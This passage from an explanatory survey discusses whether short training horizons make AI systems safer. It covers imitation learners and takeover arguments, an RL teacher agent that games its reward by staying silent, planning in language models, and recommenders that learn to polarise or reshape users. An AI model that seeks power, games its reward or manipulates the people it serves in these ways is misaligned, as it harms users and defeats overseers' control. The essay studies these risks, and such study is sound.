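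The remaining objections are more exotic. Paul Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data. It would then copy "mistakes" that those beings insert to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter answer that a simpler hypothesis always explains the same data without the beings. David Krueger argued in 2019 that "achieve X optimally" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the former. Cohen and Hutter reply that this idea would fit the data badly, since no human has ever taken over the world to be sure of achieving X. In Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story, a model concludes that it is a character in a tale about a superintelligence and acts accordingly. They answer that a human author who can describe the conquest of a fictional world still doesn't know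 how to conquer the real one.

Cohen and Hutter's preprint was marked "Under review". It appears to have passed review since, as Google DeepMind's publications page now lists the paper under *AI Magazine*, a peer-reviewed journal, in an entry dated November 2025. According to Cohen and Hutter, none of the six objections had been peer-reviewed.

### Where the argument is weakest

Nobody has taken over the world partly because nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what a person would do with the ability to overpower everyone else. An imitator that had this ability would have no example to copy. Many rulers have taken all the power they could get. The claim that few people would accept human extinction is more plausible, since even a tyrant needs subjects, but it doesn't rule out a permanent dictatorship.

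Real imitation systems also make mistakes. A mistake can put the system in a situation that no person in its data ever faced, which makes another mistake more likely. Even without that effect, if each of 1,000 actions has a 99.9% chance of being human-like, there is only a 37% chance that all of them will be. Most of these errors would be harmless, because a takeover requires a long series of strange actions that happen to work together.

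*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a theoretical imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure. If an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout, the paper gives a guaranteed upper limit on its probability with the imitator in charge. The requests for help quickly become rarer. But the method needs far too much computation to run as specified, and ordinary language models have no such guarantee.

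Unusual prompts are a problem even for accurate imitation. A language model imitates whoever seems likely to have written the text so far, which could be a fraudster. Cohen and Hutter accept that someone could deliberately set up the superintelligence story, and mention ChaosGPT, an agent whose creator told it to destroy humanity. Their defence, that human authors don't know how to take over the world, doesn't cover smaller crimes such as fraud, which people know how to commit and have written about at length.

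Many of the people in the training data have long-term plans. They save for retirement, hide mistakes from their managers and fight dismissal, and an imitator may do the same when the context calls for it. Its behaviour can then have a long goal horizon even though its training horizon is little more than a word. It would seek power about as much as people do, which is much less than an ideal long-term planner might but more than an ad selector does.

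Human-level ability limits a single imitator more than it limits a large group of them. 100,000 copies running at ten times human speed would do a million years of human work every year. No organisation in history has resembled that, so the fact that none has seized total control is only weak evidence that the copies couldn't. They would still need a common purpose. If they imitated 100,000 different people, they might disagree as much as people do, but copies of one model with the same prompt might cooperate much more easily.

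Imitation also does not reliably keep ability at the human level. Yudkowsky has pointed out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" on a web page only has to multiply two primes, but a model has to factorise 8,633 to predict the rest of the line. Similarly, a scientist can write down an experiment's result, while the model has to work out what it would have been. Training therefore rewards abilities that the writers lacked, as far as the model can acquire them.

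Cohen and Hutter's argument partly holds despite this, because it concerns what the system does with its abilities. A model that can factorise large numbers still gets its best score by writing what a person would have written. But the extra ability remains in the network, and later training for results can redirect it to other uses.

### In what sense is next-word training short-sighted?

If a model could choose the text it had to predict, it might write "ha ha ha" forever, because the next word would always be easy to predict. Next-word training never rewards this, because the human text is fixed in advance. It does reward computation at one word that helps predict later words, even if it makes the current prediction slightly worse.

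Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much language models prepare for later words. They distinguish *pre-caching*, where the model computes something useless for the current word in order to help with later ones, from *breadcrumbs*, where the computation that helps with the current word also happens to help with later ones. To separate the two, they trained some models "myopically", by blocking the part of each update that would adjust the computation at one word for the benefit of later words. If ordinary training produces much better models than myopic training, pre-caching must matter.

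The first experiment used an artificial task that strongly favours pre-caching. At each step, the model receives a random number and usually only has to repeat it. Occasionally it has to output the sum of a sine function applied to each of the previous ten numbers, which is too much for a small network to calculate all at once. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, hardly better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The ordinary models computed each sine in advance, even when the sum was required only 1% of the time and about 90% of the sines were never needed.

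The difference was much smaller on ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained a language model with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter design both ways. The average penalty per token was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. It was 5.33 for a version that couldn't use its computation from earlier words at all, so most of the benefit of earlier computation came from breadcrumbs. In a second experiment, with the Pythia models, pre-caching was more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. These models are all tiny by current standards, so the trend may be more informative than the size of the gap.

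Anthropic's 2025 study of rhymes looked for planning in a more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model began the second, they found internal activity that represented "rabbit". When they suppressed it, the model often wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. When they inserted activity for "green", the model produced "green" even though it doesn't rhyme.

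Maar and colleagues note that that evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't inspect. The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had also received further training after learning to predict text, so the study can't show that next-word training alone produces such planning. Maar and colleagues therefore tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including versions that had only learned to predict text.

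Researchers altered each model's internal activity at a single point near the end of the first line, to push the model towards a different rhyme. One model had continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", with new words in the middle as well as at the end. The researchers also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. All the models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that they had chosen the words in the middle of the line to lead up to it.

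*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used a stricter test and found less planning. The test requires that a model's internal representation of a future word both cause that word and shape the text before it to fit. In the Qwen-3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model usually met this standard on short phrases. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it wrote "an" because it internally represented the upcoming word "accountant", while the smallest models always wrote "a". With couplets, the larger models often picked a rhyme in advance, but the words leading up to it didn't make that rhyme any more likely.

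*Where's the Plan?* (2026) also reports an increase with model size. Its researchers tried to read the coming rhyme from a model's internal activity at the line break and again at the first word of the next line. In the Gemma-3 family, the line break's advantage over the first word grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. However, Hanna and Ameisen warn that a network doesn't necessarily use the information that researchers can read from it with such methods.

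Next-word training can be short-sighted and still produce a model that plans rhymes. Poets choose the middle of a line to suit its ending, so a model that has guessed the ending will predict the middle better. The model can learn this foresight from people without being rewarded for later results, and the plans in these studies extend only to the end of a line. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that next-word training puts little pressure on models to plan, because the human text supplies the right word even when the model has failed to prepare for it. A model trained by RL on its own text must continue from the words it chose earlier, so it may learn to plan further ahead.

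### What happens when RL follows imitation?

Developers often train a language model to imitate people first and then use RL to make it more useful. To keep the RL agent from drifting into strange behaviour, they subtract a penalty from its reward for departing from the imitator. The usual measure of this departure is the *KL divergence*. For a single choice it is

KL(agent ‖ imitator) = Σ P(a) log [P(a)/Q(a)]

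where P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities that the agent and the imitator give to action a. If the imitator gives an action a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the agent always takes it, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 units called *nats*. If the imitator gives the action no chance at all, the divergence is infinite, so no reward could justify taking it.

This would be very reassuring if the agent's departures were measured against real people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why measuring them against an imitator is less safe. Suppose people never take the action in the example, but the imitator gives it a 1-in-1,000 chance. That mistake adds only about 0.001 to the imitator's average penalty, so training may not correct it. The agent can then take the action every time while diverging from the imitator by 6.9 nats, even though its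 divergence from real people is infinite.

The paper's main theorem shows that such openings are hard to avoid, even for an ideal imitator. This imitator considers every hypothesis about human behaviour that a computer program could express, and gives more weight to short programs and those that have predicted well. For any hypothesis about how people act, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some event that has never happened, such as the first message dated 2030, and reward-maximising behaviour after it. Both fit the past equally well, so the data can't rule out the second hypothesis. It gets less weight only because its program is longer.

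If, for illustration, the extra instructions took 30 bits, the twin would have about a billionth of the original's weight. An agent could then switch to maximising reward after the event for a total penalty of about 21 nats, however long it continued. More training data barely helps, however careful the people in it were, because there is always some fairly simple event that hasn't happened yet.

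In an experiment, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an openly available language model, as the imitator and trained an RL agent to play a teacher talking to a student. The agent's reward was a score from 0 to 1 for how positive each student reply sounded, and an empty reply scored 0.5. Instead of the usual penalty, they gave the agent a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

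With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing, and each silence earned another 0.5. The teacher also changed the line spacing to fit more silences into the conversation. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. Another language model compared the transcripts and chose the original imitator over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

An agent allowed to depart from the imitator by 10 nats can commit to behaviour that the imitator would show in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, as the agent did. If they are right, the agent stayed within its 10-nat limit but departed from real people by more than 10 nats.

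The agent also used most of its budget early, because staying silent used little of it once silence had become the pattern. This was worthwhile because the agent gave later rewards the same weight as early ones. RL had turned a model trained on one word at a time into a system that would accept a penalty at the start of a conversation to gain more reward over the rest of it.

The experiment produced a silent teacher, which is far from a catastrophe, and Cohen and colleagues say that existing systems are too weak to show the exact failure in their theorem. The ideal imitator is also a mathematical device that nobody could build. A real network that generalises well enough to predict what would earn reward in a new situation might also be able to predict how people would behave there. But the experiment suggests that a penalty can keep an agent close to an imitator without keeping its behaviour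 human.

They propose to fix this by measuring the agent's departures from the imitator that asks for help. This imitator considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. If one of those models is correct and the person would never take some action, the imitator gives it a probability of zero, and the penalty for taking it becomes infinite. They describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". No one yet knows a practical way to approximate this imitator, and an agent penalized for departing from it would sometimes have to stop and wait for a person.

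## Can a system rewarded only for the next click learn to change its users?

A *recommender*, which picks the videos, articles or ads that each user sees, can change the people whose clicks it has to predict, whereas a language model trained on existing text can't change the text it predicts.

Suppose a user clicks on ordinary items with a probability of 0.10. The catalogue also contains a steering item, such as a series about a conspiracy theory, which the user clicks on with a probability of 0.08. After the user has been shown the steering item five times, their interests narrow and they become easier to please, so their click rate on other items rises to 0.20.

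A myopic selector never shows the steering item because its chance of a click is 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the alternative, so it gets an average of 2.0 clicks over 20 showings. A selector that maximises clicks over all 20 showings begins with the steering item and gets an average of 5 × 0.08 + 15 × 0.20 = 3.4 clicks. That is 0.10 fewer clicks than the myopic selector over the first five showings and 1.5 more over the rest.

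Now suppose the user clicks on the steering item with a probability of 0.11. The myopic selector shows it because 0.11 is more than 0.10. After five showings the user has changed, and the selector switches to the items that the user now clicks on with a probability of 0.20.

| Click rate of the steering item | Selector that maximises the next click | Selector that maximises 20 showings |
|---|---|---|
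| 0.08 | Never shows it, earns 2.0 clicks | Shows it five times, earns 3.4 clicks |
| 0.11 | Shows it five times, earns 3.55 clicks | Shows it five times, earns 3.55 clicks |

With the more popular steering item, both selectors change the user in the same way, but the myopic one does so by accident. Myopia removes the incentive to invest in changing users, but users can still change. How often this happens depends on how many of the items that change users also attract immediate clicks. If a catalogue has 100 steering items and only five attract more immediate clicks than the ordinary items, a myopic selector will favour those five, while a long-horizon selector has an incentive to consider all 100. A selector that tries untested items could also start the change by chance.

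Steering can be worthwhile even for a selector with a short horizon. At a click rate of 0.08, it is worthwhile for any discount factor γ above about 0.70. That corresponds to an effective horizon of just over three showings, even though the benefit only begins with the sixth.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study such changes in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. A recommender can cause it by changing what individual users like, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. The shift isn't always bad. A collision alarm is meant to help drivers avoid the crashes it predicts, and doing so changes its future data.

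Krueger and colleagues use four terms to describe how an incentive relates to a learner:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour in question would improve performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner that would, with enough capacity and training, learn the behaviour more often than chance.
- It is *hidden* from a learner that would behave as if the incentive weren't there.
- A learner *pursues* it by actually doing the thing that improves performance.

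In the example with a click rate of 0.08, steering is worth 1.4 extra clicks, so there is an incentive to steer, but it is hidden from the myopic selector. A long-horizon selector could learn to steer, though it might never do so if it had too little data to detect the effect.

Hiding an incentive is less secure than removing it, because the extra clicks remain available to any later version of the system that can detect them. Hiding it also doesn't give the system a reason to leave users as they are. Krueger and colleagues think this is often an advantage, since people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

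### How myopic training can fail

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests to find out which training methods keep such incentives hidden. In each, a learner can do better later by making a sacrifice now, and it passes if it doesn't learn to do so.

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes perfectly predictable. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in this round and removes 1 from the next.

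The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Agent defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Agent cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore always defect, even though always defecting earns −0.5 per round in the long run and always cooperating earns 0. Cooperation counts as failure here because it gives up current reward for later reward.

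Plain training almost always passed both tests. Each update depended only on the result of the current round, so the later benefits of a sacrifice never reinforced it.

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's own training was still myopic, but large populations often failed the tests, especially when the intervals were short.

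The outer loop scores learners on results that partly reflect their earlier choices. A learner that happens to make the sacrifice soon has easier data or a better starting position, so it scores well and the outer loop copies it, without any learner having to plan. In Carlsmith's terms, this lengthens the training horizon, because the later consequences of an action now affect which learners are copied.

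More surprisingly, population-based training failed the second test even when it selected learners after every round using only that round's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because an agent's current move is correlated with its previous one. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting earns 0.5 in that round, then −0.5 in every later round if it keeps defecting, while steady cooperators earn 0. Selecting on a single round's reward therefore tends to remove established defectors.

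To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers tried an outer loop that instead used RL to maximise the total reward over each interval. It failed only when the interval was longer than one round, as expected if the longer training horizon was the cause.

They also tested Q-learning, an RL method that estimates the value of each action, with γ = 0 and no outer loop. It failed in 10 of 30 runs, cooperating most of the time. The agent averaged its past rewards for each move without accounting for its previous move. Because it usually repeated itself, its average for defecting included many rounds that followed another defection, which made defecting look worse than it was. The result is fragile, since it occurred only when the researchers gave the agent an artificial memory of defecting and a favourable starting position. Without them, the agent always learned to defect.

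The Q-learning agent in effect treated its task as a bandit problem, as if its choices didn't affect its later situation. When an agent's choices do affect its later situation, setting the discount factor γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

A company could create an outer loop without population-based training. For example, it might run ten versions of a click predictor on separate groups of users for a month, then keep the version with the highest click rate in the final week. Each version trains only on the next click, but the company's choice depends partly on how each version has changed its users.

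Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If one learner makes a sacrifice, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the first gains nothing over its rivals. In the two tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of plain training, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented Q-learning from settling on cooperation in any run.

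### A simulated news feed

The researchers then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation draws a user, drawing more loyal types more often. A small neural network trained to predict clicks chooses the top article, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. Users of that type then become more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interests them, and their interest in that type of article always increases.

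The simulation therefore builds in user drift, even when the recommender has no incentive to cause it. Krueger and colleagues based the increase in interest on psychological research that found people are more likely to believe a news story they have seen before. They designed the experiment to test whether an outer loop makes the drift worse.

With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. A more accurate recommender might cause more drift simply because it shows people more of what they like, so the researchers compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those trained with population-based training caused more drift than the others when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues infer that only recommenders that perform fairly well can exploit the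 incentive to change users.

Context swapping didn't work here. The copies of the environment began with identical users, but they drifted apart as different recommenders served them, so the best recommendations in one copy could be wrong in another. Swapping made plain training less effective, and with population-based training it had no significant effect on the drift.

Krueger and colleagues call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality". The results also depended on some of its settings, including a user base that changed faster than individual users' interests. The experiment is evidence that the choice of training method can increase drift even when the stated objective stays the same, but it can't show how much real users would change.

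### Recommenders that plan ahead

Some recommenders use RL with a long training horizon because their developers want users to stay engaged over many sessions. Their incentive to change users comes directly from this training objective.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use a causal diagram to explain how a recommender could learn to change its users. A recommendation can affect a user's opinions, which affect later clicks and therefore the recommender's reward. If the recommender can get more reward by changing opinions, changing them becomes an instrumental goal. They call this *user tampering*. Their definition requires such an incentive, so it excludes purely accidental steering.

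To see whether RL would learn to tamper, they simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It trained on five users with different preferences. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever partisan users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%. This simplifies an effect found in studies of social media users.

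The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It spent most of the first quarter inferring the user's politics. During the second quarter it mainly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, despite the low click rate, and did the reverse for right-wing users. In the second half it showed them articles from their own side, which they were now more likely to click on. It didn't do this to the centrist user, whose preferences it couldn't change in the simulation.

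The first section of the figures for the strong left user shows why changing a user could increase total clicks. Showing this user eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about 2.4 expected clicks. If those articles push the user to the 75% limit, 15 later recommendations gain an extra 5.25 expected clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a much simpler rule, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned about as much reward as the RL recommender, which suggests that a recommender may not need to tamper with users to perform well. RL still learned to tamper each time they retrained it. Some of the simple rule's random recommendations would also have polarised users by chance.

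The study compared long-horizon RL with simple rules, so it couldn't isolate the effect of the horizon. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) came closer by comparing a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one, both trained with the same algorithm, possible recommendations and simulated users.

The study represented a user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users began near 130°, but a recommender could achieve higher engagement with users near 80° or 270°, because their choices were less random. Users gradually adopted preferences that suited what they expected to see. The long-horizon recommender moved them strongly towards one region of the circle. The myopic recommender had the same kind of effect, but it was "much less pronounced".

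Carroll and colleagues gave the items that users chose three scores, based on how well they matched the users' preferences at the time, the users' original preferences, and the preferences the users would have developed if they had seen random items. They also trained versions of the system to score highly on all three measures, which penalised them for changing users in ways that lowered the last two scores.

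| Recommender | Appeal at the time | Appeal to original preferences | Appeal to preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the longer horizon increased engagement by nearly a third, but the recommender chose items that didn't suit users' original preferences. When the penalty was added, the long-horizon recommender protected those preferences better than either myopic version. Avoiding gradual change also takes foresight, and a myopic recommender can't account for where a series of recommendations will lead.

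This is an exception to the idea that a shorter horizon is safer, but it depends on having a good measure of unwanted change. Carroll and colleagues had perfect access to their simulated users' preferences, which no company has. When they instead estimated preferences from users' choices, the long-horizon recommenders with and without the penalty kept the same ranking. However, the estimates overrated the one without the penalty, giving it a combined score of 8.91 instead of the true 6.33.

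They also acknowledge choosing a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences. In other settings, such a recommender might gain nothing from changing its users.

### Predictions that help to make themselves true

A system can also influence people through ordinary retraining, with no outer loop and no reward for later results. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect the outcomes they are about. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A recommender that predicts someone will like a video may display it prominently, which makes a click more likely.

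The paper illustrates retraining with a biased coin, but the same math can describe a viewer choosing between two videos. Suppose the viewer would pick the first video 60% of the time without any influence. The recommender shows that video more prominently when it predicts a higher chance of the viewer picking it, so each percentage point above 50% in the prediction adds 0.3 points to the actual chance.

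A model that starts by predicting a 50% chance that the viewer will pick the first video has no influence on the choice, and the viewer picks that video 60% of the time. The developers retrain the model on that data, so it predicts 60%, which raises the actual rate to 63%. They retrain it again, and the rate rises to 63.9%. With further retraining, the rate settles at about 64.3%, where the prediction matches the outcome.

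In general, if the viewer's original preference is μ above one half and the strength of the influence is ε, the prediction settles at

1/2 + μ/(1−ε)

Here μ = 0.10 and ε = 0.3. Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point *performatively stable*, because retraining the model on data it helped produce leaves it unchanged. Each round of training only fits the latest data, but the viewer ends up choosing the first video 4.3 percentage points more often than before. The model looks perfectly accurate, and the data don't show that part of its accuracy comes from its own influence on the viewer.

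A system that took its influence into account would make a higher prediction. To minimise its average squared error after the viewer responds, it should predict 1/2 + μ/(1−2ε), or 75%. The viewer would then pick the first video only 67.5% of the time, but the average squared error would still fall from 0.230 to 0.225 because a more one-sided choice is easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues' first test had a similar trade-off, in which a deliberate error made the later data easier to predict.

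In this example, ordinary retraining moves the viewer 4.3 points, and the system that optimises its influence moves them 7.5. If ε were 0.1, the figures would be about 1.1 and 1.25, so planning would add very little. Myopia matters more when a system strongly influences people.

Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model. Suppose everyone avoids a road when a model predicts heavy traffic and uses it when the model predicts light traffic. Each forecast makes the opposite come true, so retraining switches the forecast back and forth forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the model's influence is weak enough and the error formula meets certain conditions on curvature and smoothness. They tested convergence with real credit data, but simulated how loan applicants would respond to the model.

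In their survey of later work, *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish predicting people as they are (*learning*) from moving them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable (*steering*). They compare stable points to echo chambers, because a model at a stable point receives only data that agree with it. They also show that, under suitable conditions, a company's gain from steering is limited by its *performative power*, the average amount by which it can change people's data. A small website may therefore have little to gain from steering, even if its recommender plans far ahead.

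*Performative Power* (2022) applies this idea to real search advertising. Moving an ad from the second position to the first increased its clicks by 0.0048 per showing, about 21% of the second position's average rate. If a model puts an ad first because it predicts more clicks, the position itself will cause some of those clicks. Engineers who retrain the model without correcting for this will overestimate the ad's appeal. Position can increase clicks without changing what users want, so the increase isn't evidence that the system has altered their preferences.

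### How much of this happens to real users?

Most of these studies' evidence for lasting preference changes comes from simulations whose designers decided how users would respond. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), researchers either adapt existing models of how preferences change or learn a model from data. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable, manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

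Language models offer a newer way to simulate users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users browsed recommendations that contained only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate those genres higher and very different genres lower. The researchers say the result needs more validation. It is also hard to know whether the language model is responding as a viewer would or repeating what people have written about the effects of exposure.

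Experiments on real users have found changes in behaviour, but these are hard to interpret. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one at the furniture retailer Wayfair that compared the company's recommender with a list of popular products. The recommender led customers to search and click more and made them more likely to buy. It may have changed what they wanted, or it may just have found products that suited them.

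*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform that provides stronger evidence of a feedback loop. The experiment tested a campaign of sleep reminders intended to reduce late-night viewing. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender changing what it showed after the campaign revealed strong demand for the content it promoted.

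This outcome could have happened without anyone planning it or the system aiming to keep people awake. But if Luo and colleagues are right that the demand already existed, the recommender found that demand rather than creating it. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, this looks more like learning than steering.

Ordinary usage records often can't show whether a prediction or the user's own characteristics caused an outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that this can happen when the prediction follows directly from those characteristics. One solution is to randomise some predictions and record them along with what users do next.

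A direct test of the horizon's effect would randomly assign people to a myopic recommender, a long-horizon recommender or random items for several months. Researchers would then show everyone the same selection of items and compare their choices. None of these studies ran such a test, and Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that experimenting on real users would raise ethical questions.

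## What harm have ads and feeds built on immediate metrics done?

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to find out who would see them. They asked Facebook to optimise for link clicks, so the objective rewarded only a click on the ad and nothing that happened later. They gave most ads a budget of $20 a day and usually stopped them after six hours.

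Researchers specified the same target audience for three kinds of job ads, but the ads reached different groups. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. Housing ads with identical targeting and budgets also reached different groups, with an audience that was over 72% Black for some ads and about 51% Black for others.

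An ad auction can turn small differences in predicted clicks into large differences like these. Suppose an advertiser bids $1.00 per click for a job ad, and the system predicts that 1.2% of men and 1.0% of women will click. The ad's score is the bid times the click probability, which is 0.012 for men and 0.010 for women. If the best rival ad scores 0.011 for everyone, the job ad wins every auction for a man and none for a woman. In practice, rival ads' scores vary and Facebook also counts an ad's quality, so the result is usually less extreme.

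The researchers ran the ads at the same time and changed only their content, which is good evidence that the content caused the skew in who saw them. But the skew could have come from Facebook's predictions or from the first viewers' clicks. To separate the two, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but the picture was still in the file. Facebook delivered the male and female versions to significantly different audiences, so its automatic classification of the images must have affected delivery.

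An ad's budget also affects who sees it. When the researchers ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience went from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% men at high ones. This is probably because women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions to show them ads.

Facebook doesn't report the race of an ad's audience, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from where Facebook delivered the ads. They used North Carolina voter records to build audiences in which the white voters lived in one set of media markets and the Black voters in another. About 10% of deliveries fell outside those markets. The study measured only who saw the ads, so it can't show how many people missed a job or a flat as a result.

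The skew in who sees job ads also doesn't show that the short horizon was to blame. A system that maximised clicks over a year would have much the same incentive to show lumber jobs to men. The skew is a side effect of an objective that neither rewards nor penalises a balanced audience, and lengthening the horizon wouldn't change that.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested whether differences in qualifications could explain why job ads reach men and women at different rates. They advertised pairs of jobs that required similar qualifications, such as delivery driving for Domino's and for Instacart, at companies whose workforces had different proportions of men and women. Facebook's delivery still differed by sex in line with the existing workforces, whereas LinkedIn's didn't.

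Facebook had already agreed, in a 2019 settlement that Ali and colleagues describe, to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age or gender. That settlement did not cover skew that arises after the advertiser has made its choices. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Facebook's parent company, Meta, paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a system that reduces the gap between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who see it. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on whether Facebook's ad delivery system had broken the law.

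### Users who learn to ignore ads

Immediate metrics can also mislead the company that relies on them. Internet companies usually test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. If Google shows one group more search ads, that group clicks on more ads during the test. But if the extra ads are poor, people may gradually learn to ignore ads, and a short test will miss most of this effect.

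*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured the effect of the ads people see on their later clicking. Two random groups of users see different ads for weeks or months, and then both groups see the same ads. Any remaining difference in their click rates must come from what the users have learned. Random assignment makes this a causal result, and it is one of the few direct demonstrations that a deployed ad system changes its users' later behaviour.

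The Google researchers found that users learned to click on ads less after seeing irrelevant ads and poor landing pages, and more after seeing good ones. If extra ads raised clicks by 5% at once but eventually made users 8% less likely to click, clicks would end up at 1.05 × 0.92, or about 97% of where they started. A company relying on a short test would see only the initial gain and adopt a change that loses money.

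Google used the findings to give ad quality more weight in its auction and to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages. A longer horizon served users here because annoying them also hurt revenue. The company itself adopted this longer horizon when deciding which changes to keep.

This alignment of interests isn't guaranteed. If the experiments had shown that low-quality ads built a profitable habit, the same method would have favored showing more of them.

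### What ranked feeds show people

Social media feeds raise a different concern, because the posts that get the most reactions may be the ones that make people angry. The ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 estimated the probability of a like, a reply or another reaction to each post, and scored the post by a weighted sum of these estimates. The horizon was the user's response to that post, apart from some allowance for a conversation that continued.

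*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) compared this ranking with a chronological feed of posts from the accounts each user followed. Users rated posts from both versions of their own feed. The ranked feed contained more emotional posts and more hostility towards the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. They also didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

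Comparing two feeds for the same person at the same moment gives good evidence of what the ranking promotes, but it can't show whether anyone's views changed over the following months. The researchers also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility but may have strengthened echo chambers by favouring posts from the user's own side.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested whether feed ranking changes political views. During the 2020 US election, the researchers worked with Meta to randomly assign consenting Facebook and Instagram users to either the normal ranked feed or a chronological one for three months. The ranked feeds relied heavily on predictions of how users would react to each post, which is again a short horizon.

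The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms, but Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on polarisation or other key political attitudes. Related experiments in the same project gave similar results. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* describes one in which researchers removed most reshared posts from people's feeds for three months. Participants saw much less political news and learned less about current events, but their attitudes didn't change significantly. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that reducing posts from politically like-minded sources didn't change attitudes either.

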